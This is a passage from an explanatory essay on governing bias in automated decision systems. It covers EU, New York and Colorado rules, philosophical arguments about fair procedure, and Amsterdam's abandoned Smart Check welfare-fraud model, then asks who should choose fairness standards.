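The European Union's AI Act is binding and more specific. It imposes special duties on providers of "high-risk" systems, meaning the companies that develop them or have them developed. Most systems for hiring people or scoring their creditworthiness count as high-risk.

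The European Commission's *Article 10* requires providers to examine their data for biases that could well endanger people's health or safety, harm their fundamental rights, or "lead to discrimination prohibited under Union law," and to take "appropriate measures to detect, prevent and mitigate" those biases. The data must also be "relevant, sufficiently representative, and to the best extent possible, free of errors."

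The Act partly answers what counts as bias by referring to discrimination law, which brings in the proportionality test that European courts already apply to indirect discrimination. A lender therefore can't declare that a disparity doesn't concern it, but it still has to guess how a court would weigh the disparity against the lender's aims.

Article 10 of the Act requires data to be "sufficiently representative" and to have appropriate statistical properties for the groups on whom the provider intends the system to be used. This is a reason to care about the estimate for group B in the earlier sampling example, where the typical error was 4.9 points with a proportional sample and 2.2 with an even one. But the Act sets no numerical limit, so people can still disagree about which error is small enough.

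These duties don't apply yet. They were due to start on August 2, 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the digital omnibus, postponed them to December 2, 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit, and to August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. They were delayed mainly because neither the technical standards nor the national authorities were ready.

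The omnibus also changed the rule on sensitive data. A lender can't measure a gap between ethnic groups without knowing or estimating its applicants' ethnicity, and European data protection law restricts using this information. The original Act let providers of high-risk systems use it to find and correct bias. A new Article 4a extends this permission to companies that use high-risk systems, and to those that provide or use other AI systems and models. The European Commission had proposed requiring only that the use be necessary, but lawmakers restored the test of "strict necessity", according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026).

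To meet that test, a company must show that other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough. It must also delete the sensitive data once it has corrected the bias, and it must not let other parties access them. The limit on access protects applicants' privacy but may make it harder to hire an outside auditor. The new permission does not require companies to look for bias, so a company that would rather not know about a disparity can decline to use it.

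### A European standard for bias

A technical standard could supply what Article 10 leaves out. CEN and CENELEC, two official European standards organisations, are writing one called prEN 18283. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the Commission will review each standard written for the Act and list it in the EU's Official Journal if it reflects the law accurately. Companies that follow a listed standard are presumed to comply with the requirements it covers.

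The bias standard is not finished. Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg's standards authorities, listed it as under development in July, and the German standards institute DIN now lists a draft dated November 2026. To save time, CEN and CENELEC (2025) decided that standards for the Act can skip the formal vote if the public consultation on a draft has a positive outcome. They would then address any comments in the next version. ETUC's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026) points out that ISO/IEC 42001 is not intended to fill the gap.

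The draft's scope, as given in DIN's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), includes bias "unwanted by the AI Provider and AI Deployer according to their specification." If that were the whole definition, companies would choose the standard by which others judge them. The hospital software described earlier would have passed, because it predicted medical costs as its developer intended.

The draft covers such bias "in the context of the AI Act", so the final definition may be broader and also include disparities that a company accepts but the law forbids. *Standardised bias?*, an article about the role of standards bodies, doubts whether these bodies can or should settle matters of fundamental rights. The problem also depends on who sits on their committees.

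### New York's published ratios

New York City's Local Law 144, which the city began to enforce in July 2023, takes a simpler approach. An employer that uses certain automated tools to choose people for jobs or promotions must have an independent auditor test them every year, and must publish a summary of the results. The auditor calculates impact ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of them. For tools that select people, this is the same ratio that the four-fifths rule uses.

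An employer with the same figures as the lender would publish a ratio of 0.79 for group B. The city law would require nothing more, even if the ratio were 0.10, although a ratio that low might create problems under other laws. The ratio also does not measure errors, since a predictor that makes none can have a lower ratio than a coin toss.

In *Null Compliance*, Lucas Wright and colleagues (2024) had 155 student investigators search the websites of 391 employers for the audit reports and applicant notices required by New York City's Local Law 144. They found audit reports from 18 employers and notices from 13. The researchers couldn't tell how many of the others were breaking the law, because the law covers only tools that substantially assist or replace human judgement, and each employer decides whether its own tool meets that definition. An employer whose audit shows an embarrassing disparity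 between groups has a reason to decide that its tool isn't covered. The 18 published audits therefore probably don't represent hiring software in general.

Officials have added little information. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller reported that the city agency responsible for enforcing the law had received only two complaints in two years. The agency had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the comptroller's auditors found at least 17 potential cases among the same companies. When the auditors called the city's helpline with test complaints, operators misdirected three-quarters of the calls. These findings are good evidence that the city enforced the law badly, but they don't show that published ratios would be useless under better enforcement.

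### Colorado's two laws

Colorado's 2024 law included a duty about results as well as procedures. It would have required companies that developed or used high-risk AI to use "reasonable care to protect consumers from any known or reasonably foreseeable risks" of algorithmic discrimination. The law defined algorithmic discrimination as unlawful differential treatment or impact, so it borrowed its standard from existing discrimination law, as the EU does.

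The duty never took effect. Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement law on May 14, 2026, weeks before the original was due to start on June 30 (Morrison Foerster, 2026). The replacement, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189*, contains no general duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination. It also drops mandatory risk management programmes and annual impact assessments, which were two of the old law's most burdensome requirements according to Mondaq's *Colorado Governor Signs SB 189, Significantly Amending the State's AI Law*.

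| | 2024 law | 2026 law |
|---|---|---|
| Duty of care against algorithmic discrimination | Yes | No |
| Risk management programme and impact assessments | Yes | No |
| Notice that a company is using AI in the decision | Yes | Yes |
| Explanation after an adverse decision | Yes | Yes, within 30 days |
| Correction of wrong data | Yes | Yes, but not of scores or predictions |
| Human review | Yes, if technically feasible | Yes, if commercially reasonable |
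| Effect of following the required steps | Presumption of reasonable care | No defence to a claim under other laws |

Discrimination that was already illegal in Colorado is still illegal. Under the new law, developers and users of these systems can both be liable under the state's anti-discrimination laws, in proportion to their fault, and neither can use a contract to shift liability for its own discrimination to the other. But the general duty to look for disparities before anyone complains is gone. This is a serious loss on Moreau's view that neglecting people's interests can wrong them.

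The remaining rights help individuals with some kinds of bad data. Suppose the lender refuses a woman in group B because its files wrongly show that she missed a payment. She could find the mistake and have the lender correct it. She would have more trouble with the strict debt collector, because in that case her late payment is real and she has no way to know that the lender overlooked similar ones in group A. If her file is accurate but an employer underpaid her, there is nothing to correct. She may still get a human reviewer, who must not default to the software's output, but the law sets no standard for deciding whether low wages should count against her.

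Some organisations are largely exempt. A Colorado hospital that used software to select patients for extra care would usually only have to give patients a general notice that it uses advanced technologies.

The law takes effect on January 1, 2027, unless xAI's lawsuit delays it (Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026)). The attorney general must adopt rules on explanations, corrections and human review by then, and has scheduled a hearing on them for October 26. The rules may clarify when software "materially" influences a decision, which determines who has to comply.

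### The argument that steps are not enough

These frameworks differ a great deal, but a general argument suggests that none of them could settle the matter through procedure alone.

1. Steps such as testing and mitigation need a criterion of success. Without one, nobody can tell whether a test has found bias or whether a developer has reduced it enough.
2. That criterion is normative, because it depends on which standard a system ought to meet and how large a gap people ought to accept.
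3. Procedural frameworks leave the criterion to the organisations that use them.
4. So an organisation can follow a framework perfectly and still not have settled whether its system is biased or its disparities are acceptable.

Two lenders can do what NIST recommends and still make opposite decisions about the same model, and nothing in NIST's framework shows which of them is right. Suppose both get the figures in the first lending example. One has decided that error rates may differ by no more than 5 points, so it records that it found no difference and keeps the model. The other has decided that the ratio of selection rates must be at least 0.8, so it records a ratio of 0.786 and builds a new model.

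The third step is too strong for the AI Act and Colorado's 2024 law, since both borrow a standard from discrimination law. But legislators and courts supplied that standard, so these laws don't show that procedure alone can settle the question. The same is true of frameworks that include a number, like the four-fifths rule, because somebody had to judge that 80% was a sensible threshold for further scrutiny.

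The standard is also not always controversial. The British benefits system described earlier got some claimants' monthly incomes wrong, which is clear without a theory of welfare. Procedures can settle questions like this because everyone already accepts the standard, but they have difficulty when people disagree about what the standard should be.

### When a fair process makes its result fair

A defender of procedure could argue that the right answer is whatever a fair process produces. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), the philosopher John Rawls distinguished three ways a procedure can relate to a just result.

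- In perfect procedural justice, people know what a fair result is and have a procedure that is sure to produce it. If several people want equal slices of a cake, one person can cut it and take the last slice.
- In imperfect procedural justice, people know what the right result is but have no procedure that always reaches it. A criminal trial should convict the guilty and only the guilty, but even a properly run trial can get this wrong.
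- In pure procedural justice, there is no independent test of the result. If people freely make a series of fair bets, however the money ends up is fair.

The argument would fail if bias assessments were a case of pure procedural justice, in which an outcome is fair because a fair process produced it. The process would then provide the criterion that it seems to lack.

Procedural frameworks do settle the question in some cases. Suppose a hospital programme has 10 places for 100 equally ill patients, 50 from each of two groups, and the hospital draws lots. About one time in three, one group will get at least seven places. The other group's selection rate is then at most 43% of the first group's, far below the four-fifths threshold, but the hospital has treated no patient unfairly.

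The lottery is fair only because the patients are equally ill. If the hospital had used predicted costs to decide who could enter, it would have left out some of the sickest Black patients, and an honest draw afterwards would not have made up for that. So even this lottery depends on a separate standard for who should be in it.

Most of the decisions that AI frameworks cover are more like trials than bets, because the result can be wrong even when the procedure was followed. A lender can complete every step and still reject an applicant who would have repaid, for example because a debt collector's entry was wrong. Gamblers also agree to the rules before they know who will win, whereas a lender that compares several measures of fairness and then adopts one that it passes has chosen the rule after seeing the results.

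Rawls used pure procedural justice to arrange a society's main institutions so fairly that people wouldn't need to judge each distribution of goods. That would require, among other things, fair opportunities for people of every background. The approach offers little help to a lender whose applicants have suffered wage discrimination, because those conditions don't hold for the applicants.

### Fair process where people disagree

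Norman Daniels and James Sabin make a more modest claim for procedure. They were writing about health insurers, which can't pay for every treatment and must refuse some that would help. Reasonable people disagree about how to choose. Some would give priority to the sickest patients, while others would help whoever stands to benefit most. Since no argument has settled this, Daniels and Sabin propose that a decision is legitimate if the process meets four conditions, which they call accountability for reasonableness:

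- The decision and the reasons for it are public.
- The reasons are ones that fair-minded people would accept as relevant.
- People can challenge the decision, and the organisation can revise it in light of new evidence or arguments.
- Someone enforces the first three conditions.

This answers the argument better than Rawls's theory does because it doesn't depend on there being no right answer. On this view, people who can't agree on the answer may still have good reason to accept a decision. A hospital deciding whether to prioritize need or expected benefit could publish its choice, explain it, and hear from patients who disagree.

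The existing frameworks fall well short of these conditions. Local Law 144 makes some employers publish their ratios, but not their reasons for thinking those ratios acceptable. Colorado's new law lets an individual challenge a refusal but doesn't require the lender to explain or defend the gap between groups. The technical documentation required by the AI Act is mainly for authorities and conformity assessment bodies, not for the people affected. A company can follow NIST's framework without disclosing anything. So this reply only weakly supports these frameworks, though it suggests how to improve them.

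The second condition is also a normative criterion, as the argument implies. It would exclude "we don't like lending to group B" as a reason, but presumably not "the fairer model would cost us 2% of our profit", which even a rejected applicant might accept as relevant. People can agree that a reason is relevant and still disagree about how much it should weigh, so the process has to settle the weight too, and the result may be legitimate but mistaken.

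Some results should also be ruled out, whatever process produces them. A lender might hold public meetings, publish its reasoning, hear appeals, and still conclude that group B should face a higher threshold because its members are used to being refused. Fair-minded people would reject that reason, and its acceptance would show that the process was flawed. Daniels and Sabin's proposal therefore works best within limits that discrimination law or basic rights have already set.

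### Writing the choices down

Another defence of procedural frameworks is that they make people notice choices they would otherwise make without thinking. Article 10 covers the assumptions developers make about "the information that the data are supposed to measure and represent". The developer of the hospital software would have had to write down that medical costs stood for medical need, and a doctor reading that might well have objected. The developer later worked with researchers on a better version, which suggests it had overlooked the problem rather than chosen to ignore it.

 

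Documentation helps less when people disagree about an assumption that everyone can already see. Writing "we count low income against applicants even if an employer underpaid them" would not change the mind of a lender who thinks that is fair.

The records a framework requires also matter. New York's employers publish selection rates but not error rates, so if selection rates were similar across groups, their audits would not reveal that a tool wrongly rejected far more good candidates from one group. Written records can also become evidence in court. A lender that documents a less discriminatory model and its reasons for rejecting it makes a claimant's case easier to prove, so its lawyers may prefer vague language or no search for such models at all.

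Even so, a vague record can be useful. If the lender has to state a limit before it tests its model, it can't easily wait for the results and then pick whichever measure makes it look good. The limit may still be wrong, but critics have something definite to dispute. Amsterdam disclosed an unusual amount about a welfare model, so people there could argue about the city's actual choices.

### Compliance on paper

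The sociologist Lauren Edelman gives a reason to think procedures can do harm. American civil rights law bans discrimination but is often unclear about what employers must do to comply. In *Working Law* (2016), Edelman argues that employers responded by creating anti-discrimination policies, special offices and complaint procedures, which look like compliance whether or not they change how anyone treats workers. Over time, judges came to accept them as evidence that an employer had obeyed the law, so employers in effect helped define what the law required of them.

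Edelman and colleagues tested part of this in *When Organizations Rule* (2011), using 1,024 federal court opinions on employment discrimination from 1965 to 1999. They found that, over time, judges became more likely to defer to such structures without examining whether they worked.

New York's experience fits this account only partly, since most of the employers in the 2024 study had not even posted the paperwork. The danger is greater where a law rewards companies for completing the steps. Colorado's 2024 law would have presumed that a company used reasonable care if it met the law's requirements. These included a risk management programme, with NIST's framework and ISO/IEC 42001 as benchmarks. Both let the company set the limit, so it could have largely satisfied the law by keeping to a limit it had chosen itself. The EU's presumption of conformity could have a similar effect if the final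 bias standard relies on companies' own specifications. It could make regulators less likely to look further, though it would not protect a company from a claim under discrimination law.

By contrast, Colorado's 2026 law states that complying with it is no defence to breaking any other law. It requires less of companies, but a court has less reason to mistake the paperwork it requires for fair treatment.

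The charge of symbolic compliance doesn't apply equally to every procedure. In *Best Practices or Best Guesses?* (2006), Alexandra Kalev, Frank Dobbin and Erin Kelly analysed data from 1971 to 2002 on 708 private American workplaces. Diversity training did little to increase the share of women and Black people in management. Workplaces that made particular staff or committees responsible for progress saw larger increases, and training was more effective there too. The study didn't cover software, and employers that appointed such staff may have been more committed from the start. But it gives some reason to expect more from a framework that makes a named person accountable for a disparity than from one that only requires a report. That person would still need a standard for judging when a disparity is too large.

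## A test case in Amsterdam

Between 2019 and 2023, the city of Amsterdam built a model to help choose which welfare applications to investigate. The city took most of the steps that procedural frameworks recommend, including bias tests, impact assessments and consultation with welfare recipients. It then tried the model on real applicants and abandoned it.

Much of what outsiders know about the model, called Smart Check, comes from a 2025 investigation by the newsroom Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and the Dutch newspaper Trouw. The city gave the journalists the model, but privacy law barred the city from sharing applicants' data, so officials ran the journalists' tests and sent back the totals.

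### Why the city wanted a model

In Amsterdam, a caseworker checks each welfare application and can pass suspicious ones to investigators, who may ask for bank records, summon applicants and visit their homes unannounced. More than half of these investigations find no wrongdoing, according to Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), republished from MIT Technology Review.

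The city wanted fewer investigations, with a larger share of them justified. It also wanted to catch mistakes early, because people who receive too much money have to pay it back. Trouw's *Amsterdam Wanted To Use AI To Make Social Assistance Fairer* (2025) reports that the aim was to keep vulnerable people out of debt rather than to catch as many fraudsters as possible. The city projected that the model would spare up to 125 people from debt collection and save €2.4 million a year.

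Officials knew how badly such projects could go. An algorithm had played a leading role in an earlier national scandal, in which the authorities wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents of childcare benefit fraud. The Dutch government resigned over it in 2021. Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* describes a model in Rotterdam that ranked welfare recipients partly by their clothing and fluency in Dutch.

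### What the model learned from

The city trained Smart Check on 3,400 past investigations, each labelled by whether the case had been "investigation-worthy", which includes serious paperwork mistakes as well as fraud. Choosing this label was the first value judgement, and each caseworker who applied it made another. According to Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, the city admitted that the labelling was open to subjective interpretation. If caseworkers had judged migrants more harshly, the model could learn to do the same, as the lender's model could from the strict debt collector.

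The files also covered only people the city had chosen to investigate. More than half of the training cases had the label "investigation-worthy", but caseworkers flagged only about 7% of the beneficiary population.

The model used 15 features, such as an applicant's assets, previous benefits and number of registered addresses. The developers left out gender, nationality, age and postcodes, but knew that some of the remaining features might be proxies for them.

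Smart Check gave each application a score and flagged those above 0.56. If the scores had been accurate probabilities, that threshold would have implied that a needless investigation is about 1.3 times as bad as a missed one (0.56 ÷ 0.44). The model could not reject anyone. According to *Researchworthiness*, the model's public entry in the city's Algorithm Register, one employee would check whether a flagged application needed investigating, another would investigate it, and a third would make the final decision.

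### The objection to building it at all

In late 2021 the city presented its plan to the Participation Council, a group of up to 15 welfare recipients and advocates who advised it on welfare policy. In March 2022 the council told the city to stop. The city's own account, on Openresearch.amsterdam, gives three objections:

- Treating traits such as age as risk factors was discriminatory.
- Processing so much personal data to find a few irregularities was disproportionate. The council put the share of fraudulent applications at about 3%.
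- The city was using algorithms on its residents without transparency or democratic control.

In response, the city used fewer variables, dropped age and took more care to show that it was handling personal data responsibly, then carried on.

This answered the first objection well but the second only partly. The city could have added that caseworkers already read every application, so the model's extra intrusion was limited, and that the aim was to find costly mistakes as well as fraud. The third objection remained strong because the elected city council learned of the pilot only in March 2023, after the city had been working on the model for years.

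Paul de Koning, the consultant who managed the pilot, doubted that the Participation Council would ever have supported Smart Check, because he thought its members were too emotional about the benefits system. But the council's argument about proportionality deserved an answer regardless of how its members felt. Openresearch.amsterdam's *Guidelines for citizen participation on AI* distinguish between helping to design a system and helping to decide whether to use it, and in practice the council influenced only the design.

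Some people object to all systems of this kind. In June 2026 Amnesty International called for a ban on governments' use of risk-profiling algorithms (van Trigt, *Amnesty International: stop met risicoprofilering*, 2026). Amnesty's *Automating Suspicion* (2026) argues that risk profiling harms rights such as privacy, social security and the presumption of innocence. Better accuracy would not remove all of these harms.

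### Which measure the city chose

City officials decided that the burden of needless investigations should fall evenly on different groups, so they wanted the model to wrongly flag the same share of all the people in each group. Lighthouse compared this measure with three others, using figures for the first version of the model.

| | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the group flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
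| **Share of the group wrongly flagged (the city's measure)** | **13.7%** | **17.7%** |
| False positive rate | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Share of flags that were wrong | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The model was worse for non-Dutch applicants by the first three measures, but worse for Dutch applicants by the last, because a flag on a Dutch applicant was more likely to be a mistake. The city rejected the last measure because it thought the measure reflected the model's efficiency too much and its effects on vulnerable groups too little.

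The city's measure also makes the gap look smaller than the false positive rate does. By the city's measure, non-Dutch applicants were about 30% more likely than Dutch applicants to be wrongly flagged, but among people who did not need investigating, they were 70% more likely to be flagged. The results differ because a smaller share of the non-Dutch group could be wrongly flagged. The figures imply that only 40% of non-Dutch applicants did not need investigating, compared with 53% of Dutch applicants.

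If the city had met its standard exactly by lowering the non-Dutch figure to 13.7%, non-Dutch applicants who did not need investigating would still have had a 34% chance of being flagged, compared with 26% for their Dutch counterparts. Someone who thinks of fairness as sharing a burden between groups could accept this, but not someone who thinks that people with nothing to investigate should face the same risk whatever their nationality.

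### The first test and the correction

The city tested the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Experts re-examined the applications it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. Besides the gap between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants, the city found that the model was almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as people with a Western one. It was also 14% more likely to wrongly flag men than women.

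The team knew the project would end if it could not correct the bias, so it reweighted the training data, changing how much each past case counted. An invented example with 100 people in each group shows how reweighting works.

| | Cases | Weight of each | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Western, investigation-worthy | 40 | 1.25 | 50 |
| Western, not investigation-worthy | 60 | 0.83 | 50 |
| Non-Western, investigation-worthy | 60 | 0.83 | 50 |
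| Non-Western, not investigation-worthy | 40 | 1.25 | 50 |

These weights make both groups look equally likely to need investigating, so the model is less likely to treat features associated with a non-Western nationality as warning signs. Amsterdam changed its weights in the same directions.

Whether reweighting corrects a mistake depends on why the groups differed in the files. If caseworkers had been too quick to suspect migrants, reweighting made up for it. If migrants' applications contained more errors, perhaps because the forms are harder to complete in a second language, it hid a real difference. The city couldn't easily tell from its tests which was true, because the tests also relied on human investigators to decide which flags were wrong.

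The correction worked by the city's measure, because the reweighted model wrongly flagged almost the same share of Western and non-Western applicants. But the gap in the share of flags that were wrong grew. This is unsurprising, because flags on non-Dutch applicants were already right more often, and flagging only the more suspicious of these applicants would tend to make the flags right even more often. Developers can sometimes improve a poor model on several measures at once, so Lighthouse Reports overstates the problem when it claims that reducing one kind of gap always increases another.

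Reweighting also widened a gap for full-time parents, who already had a higher false positive rate than other people under the first model. The city told the journalists that it had not looked at whether applicants had children. It did look at sex, but did not try to correct the gap between men and women. The city therefore noticed gaps only between the groups it chose to compare, and tried to close only some of those.

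Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, warned that a model fair to migrants overall could still be unfair to migrant women, or to migrant women in certain postcodes.

### The live pilot

In 2023 the city piloted the reweighted model on nearly 1,600 real applications, and this time a flag could lead to an investigation. Lighthouse dates the pilot from June to August, while the city's documents date it from April to July or August.

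| | Nationality wrongly flagged more often | Sex wrongly flagged more often |
|---|---|---|
| Caseworkers, before the pilot | Dutch | Women |
| First model | Non-Dutch | Men |
| Reweighted model, in the pilot | Dutch | Women |

In the pilot, the model was 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men. The earlier pattern in its errors had reversed and now skewed in the same directions as the caseworkers' errors, and nobody seems to have established why.

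In internal tests, the model had been 20% more accurate than caseworkers. In the pilot, it led to more investigations than before, and Lighthouse found that these investigations were hardly any more likely to be justified. The comparison is imperfect because, according to Lighthouse, the model had completely replaced the caseworkers' screening, so there were no caseworker decisions on the same applications to compare it with. However, the Pulitzer Center article describes a human reviewing each application too.

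The city's more favourable account on Openresearch.amsterdam says the model appeared to perform better than the old method and produced fewer false positives. This is hard to reconcile with Lighthouse's findings, because more investigations with the same success rate would mean more needless ones. Lighthouse's version is better supported because Lighthouse published the totals the city had sent it, while the city's summary gives no figures.

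Lighthouse thinks the threshold was too low, and the training data help explain why. Suppose half the training cases but only 5% of real applications need investigating, and the two sets are otherwise alike. A real application with a score of 0.56 would then have only about a 6% chance of needing investigation. The city could have flagged fewer applications by raising the threshold, but this would not necessarily have removed the new gaps between groups.

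### Why the city stopped

In November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman responsible for social affairs, ended the pilot. He later said he would have found it very hard to justify a pilot that showed enormous bias. The city council agreed in April 2024 to end the project.

The city's evaluation called its findings on bias inconclusive, which is plausible with so few applications. Suppose the pilot covered 800 men and 800 women and wrongly flagged 10% of the men and 12.2% of the women, a rate 22% higher for women. If the model treated the sexes alike, a gap at least that large, in either direction, would still appear by chance about one time in six.

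De Koning and others wanted about another year of testing. Groot Wassink stopped the pilot because the city could not be certain of preventing unintended discrimination. His decision was a judgement about how large a gap, and how much doubt, the city should tolerate. Certainty is a very strict standard, since no pilot could show that a model treats every group alike. The city did not apply that standard to its caseworkers, who resumed the screening.

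### Whether careful procedure failed

De Zwart thinks it did. He told the journalists that Amsterdam had used every responsible-AI tool and still gone ahead with a fundamentally bad idea. Elisabeth IJmker, a Green member of the city council, worried that the city's many protocols had obscured political questions, such as what bias is and when profiling is justified. The timing supports them, because the Participation Council told the city to stop in March 2022 and the city did so 20 months later, after testing the model on people who needed welfare. By its own rough estimate, the city had spent €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte.

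On the other reading, the procedure worked, because the city looked for bias, found signs of it and stopped before the model had affected many people. Rotterdam, by contrast, told Lighthouse that it had never run code to test whether its model disproportionately flagged vulnerable groups. Without a monitored pilot, Amsterdam might have kept using a model it believed was fair.

This is a good defence of testing, but the test results did not determine the decision. Given the same results, the city could have stopped, spent another year improving the model, or kept it on the grounds that caseworkers had similar biases. Testing also could not have resolved the Participation Council's objection, which applied even to a model that worked as intended.

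Stopping Smart Check also left applicants subject to caseworkers' existing biases. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who worked on Smart Check, points out that going back to caseworkers was itself a decision. Jiahao Chen, an ethical-AI consultant, asks why people hold AI to a higher standard than humans. One answer is that a model repeats the same mistake across every application, whereas caseworkers differ from one another. But Amsterdam's caseworkers also made mistakes that followed a pattern, and by mid-2025 the city had repeatedly postponed a promised report on their biases.

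De Zwart would prefer an algorithm that looks for people who are entitled to welfare but have not applied. The city would still have to choose labels and decide which groups to compare, but someone the model flagged by mistake might only get an unnecessary letter rather than a visit from an investigator.

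## Who should decide

In Amsterdam, data scientists built the welfare model, welfare recipients objected to it, officials chose its fairness measure, and an alderman ended it. They had different grounds for having a say. The data scientists knew what the model could do, the welfare recipients were the people who might be investigated because of it, and the alderman answered to an elected council.

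Arguments about who should decide often combine three separate questions: who has the knowledge, who has the right, and who is accountable for the result. A surgeon may know best whether an operation would work, but the patient has the right to refuse it, and the hospital may have to pay if the surgeon is careless.

### Developers and technical experts

One reason to let experts decide is that they know which options exist. Laypeople might ask a lender for both equal error rates and predictive parity, which no imperfect model can provide when base rates differ. Some philosophers also judge a decision procedure only by its results. On this view, if experts get the best results, nobody else needs a say. *A Relational Justification of AI Democratization* (Wielinga and Buijsman, 2024) describes Holm as arguing that accuracy and fairness fully explain why an algorithm for medical referrals is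 legitimate.

But knowing what an option costs doesn't settle who should pay for it. Among the lender's alternative models, one earned the same profit as its current model, and another earned 2% less but approved 19 more people in group B. An engineer can calculate those figures, but engineering expertise can't settle whether 19 loans are worth 2% of the profit. The philosopher David Estlund objects more generally that being right about what to do doesn't entitle anyone to impose it on others.

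One compromise, proposed in *The urban right to AI* (2026) for AI in public spaces, is for residents to control the objectives, constraints and acceptable risks, and for experts to work within them. This is sensible, but some value judgements look technical until somebody examines them. For example, the developer of the hospital software chose medical costs as its target, and residents who had only set the objective of "helping the sickest patients" might never have heard about that choice.

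### The organisation and its customers

A lender can argue that it is risking its own money and that anyone who dislikes its rules can go elsewhere. Different lenders could try different rules and publish them, without anyone having to settle what fairness requires for everyone.

This argument holds only if the lenders make their decisions differently. Suppose an applicant who would repay has a 20% chance of being wrongly refused by each of three lenders. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that all three refuse her is 0.8%. If all three use the same scoring tool with the same threshold, the chance is 20%.

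Disclosure helps less than it seems to, because an applicant sees only her own result and can't choose a system with a smaller gap between groups. Pamuk's *Beyond Transparency* also argues that transparency and individual explanations promise to empower people but can leave them dependent on others.

Cheaper access to AI doesn't give people a say over it. *Democratising AI* (2023) distinguishes wider use of AI, wider involvement in developing it, wider sharing of its profits, and democratic control over its governance. The paper gives priority to the last, because people might decide democratically to restrict access.

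### Legislatures and courts

A legislature has the strongest claim to make decisions that bind people who disagree, because citizens have equal votes and can remove members who choose badly. Even *Power to the People?* (2022), a paper sympathetic to public participation in AI, says that participation is not the best way to settle values that belong in law, and that coercive law enforcement needs stronger forms of legitimacy.

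But laws leave gaps. Wielinga and Buijsman imagine a law that requires watermarks on everything a generative model produces. Passing it wouldn't mean the public had agreed to let companies replace translators with such models. Legislators can also listen to some people more than others. *“Democratizing AI” and the Concern of Algorithmic Injustice* (Lin, 2024) cites research finding that US policy favours industry and people with the highest incomes over the middle and working classes. It may also be unclear which legislature should decide, as the dispute between Colorado and the federal government shows.

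Courts hear both sides, give reasons, and can protect a minority that loses every vote. But they have to wait for someone to sue, and an applicant may not know that software treated her group differently. Judges also have less authority to make policy. If a statute doesn't specify how much profit a lender must give up for a smaller gap between groups, a judge who picks a figure is making a choice that voters can't easily reverse.

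### Regulators and standards bodies

A regulator can employ statisticians, demand a company's data and revise its guidance more quickly than a legislature can pass a law. Its authority comes from elected lawmakers. Under the EU's AI Act, though, much of the detail will come from CEN and CENELEC, the private organisations writing the European bias standard. Veale's *Value-Laden Areas for Standardisation in the AI Act* identifies value-laden choices that such a body would have to make under the original proposal.

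The objection to this arrangement runs as follows:

1. The Act uses general terms, such as "sufficiently representative" data.
2. Standards will say what those terms mean in practice.
3. Companies may interpret the Act for themselves, but following an approved standard is cheaper and safer, so most will do that.
4. The people who write the standards will therefore make the rules in practice.
5. They work in private bodies, and the European Parliament has no binding veto over the standards.
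6. Private bodies have no authority to make political choices, such as how much more error a minority should bear.

The membership of these bodies makes the problem worse. *Bias baked in* (Corporate Europe Observatory, 2025) found that it is heavily skewed towards the technology industry. *Inclusive AI governance* (Galvagna, 2023) concluded that the bodies seem to lack both the expertise and the legitimacy to interpret fundamental rights.

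Defenders can point out that a common standard saves companies from facing 27 national interpretations, and that the European Commission reviews each standard before approving it. CEPS (2023), a Brussels think tank, reported that the Commission, in its draft request, told CEN and CENELEC to include human rights experts and civil society. The public can also see more than it could before 2024, when the EU's highest court ruled, in a case about toy safety, that there was an overriding public interest in disclosing standards of this kind because they form part of EU law.

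These are good reasons to let standards bodies specify how to measure an error rate, but not how large a gap in error rates to allow. Standards bodies may not want to set that limit anyway. In a 2025 thesis, Gornet argues that they keep their standards general to avoid hard normative choices. But a vague standard leaves the choice to companies that have a stake in it.

### The case for asking the people affected

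Wong, in *Democratizing Algorithmic Fairness*, argues that choosing a fairness measure is a political task before it is a technical one. The argument has five steps:

1. An algorithm can't satisfy every popular measure of fairness at once, and fairness can conflict with other goods, such as public safety.
2. Any choice between them favours some people's interests over others'.
3. Reasonable people disagree about whose interests should prevail, and no agreed principle settles the matter.
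4. In a democracy, people whom a decision significantly affects should have a say in it, directly or indirectly.
5. So the people an algorithm affects should have a say in how it balances these interests.

To put this into practice, Wong adapts Daniels and Sabin's four conditions for a legitimate decision. An organisation would have to explain in plain language who gains and who loses from its choice. Wong also favours the philosopher Gabriele Badano's stricter test for reasons, under which decision-makers look for the option most acceptable to the people who find it least acceptable.

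Wong doesn't think a vote is enough to decide what is fair. In 2018 Nina Grgić-Hlača and colleagues asked people online which facts about a person an algorithm could fairly use, and designed algorithms around their answers. Wong objects that the participants never exchanged reasons, so they couldn't learn from the people such algorithms harm.

### The case against wider participation

Himmelreich (2022), in *Against “Democratizing AI”*, opposes involving more people in more decisions about AI. The main argument, as Maas and Moreno Inglés (2024), in *Beyond Participatory AI*, reconstruct it, is this:

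1. Participation takes time and money and can lead to worse decisions, so it needs a justification.
2. It could be justified where power is coercive, where its effects pervade people's lives, or where people have to cooperate in a shared system.
3. AI adds none of these. It is coercive only where an institution already was, such as in a court. Its pervasive effects come from the surrounding society, and it doesn't create or extend systems of cooperation.
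4. So the demand for wider participation in AI has weak grounds.

Himmelreich also argues that participation duplicates existing institutions, produces injustices because it uses so many resources, overlooks moral problems, and is the wrong kind of response to injustice.

Wong could reply that an algorithm can change who suffers from coercion without adding more coercion. Courts could detain people long before COMPAS existed, but the choice of score and cutoff affects which harmless people they detain. ProPublica found that COMPAS produced false positives more often for Black defendants.

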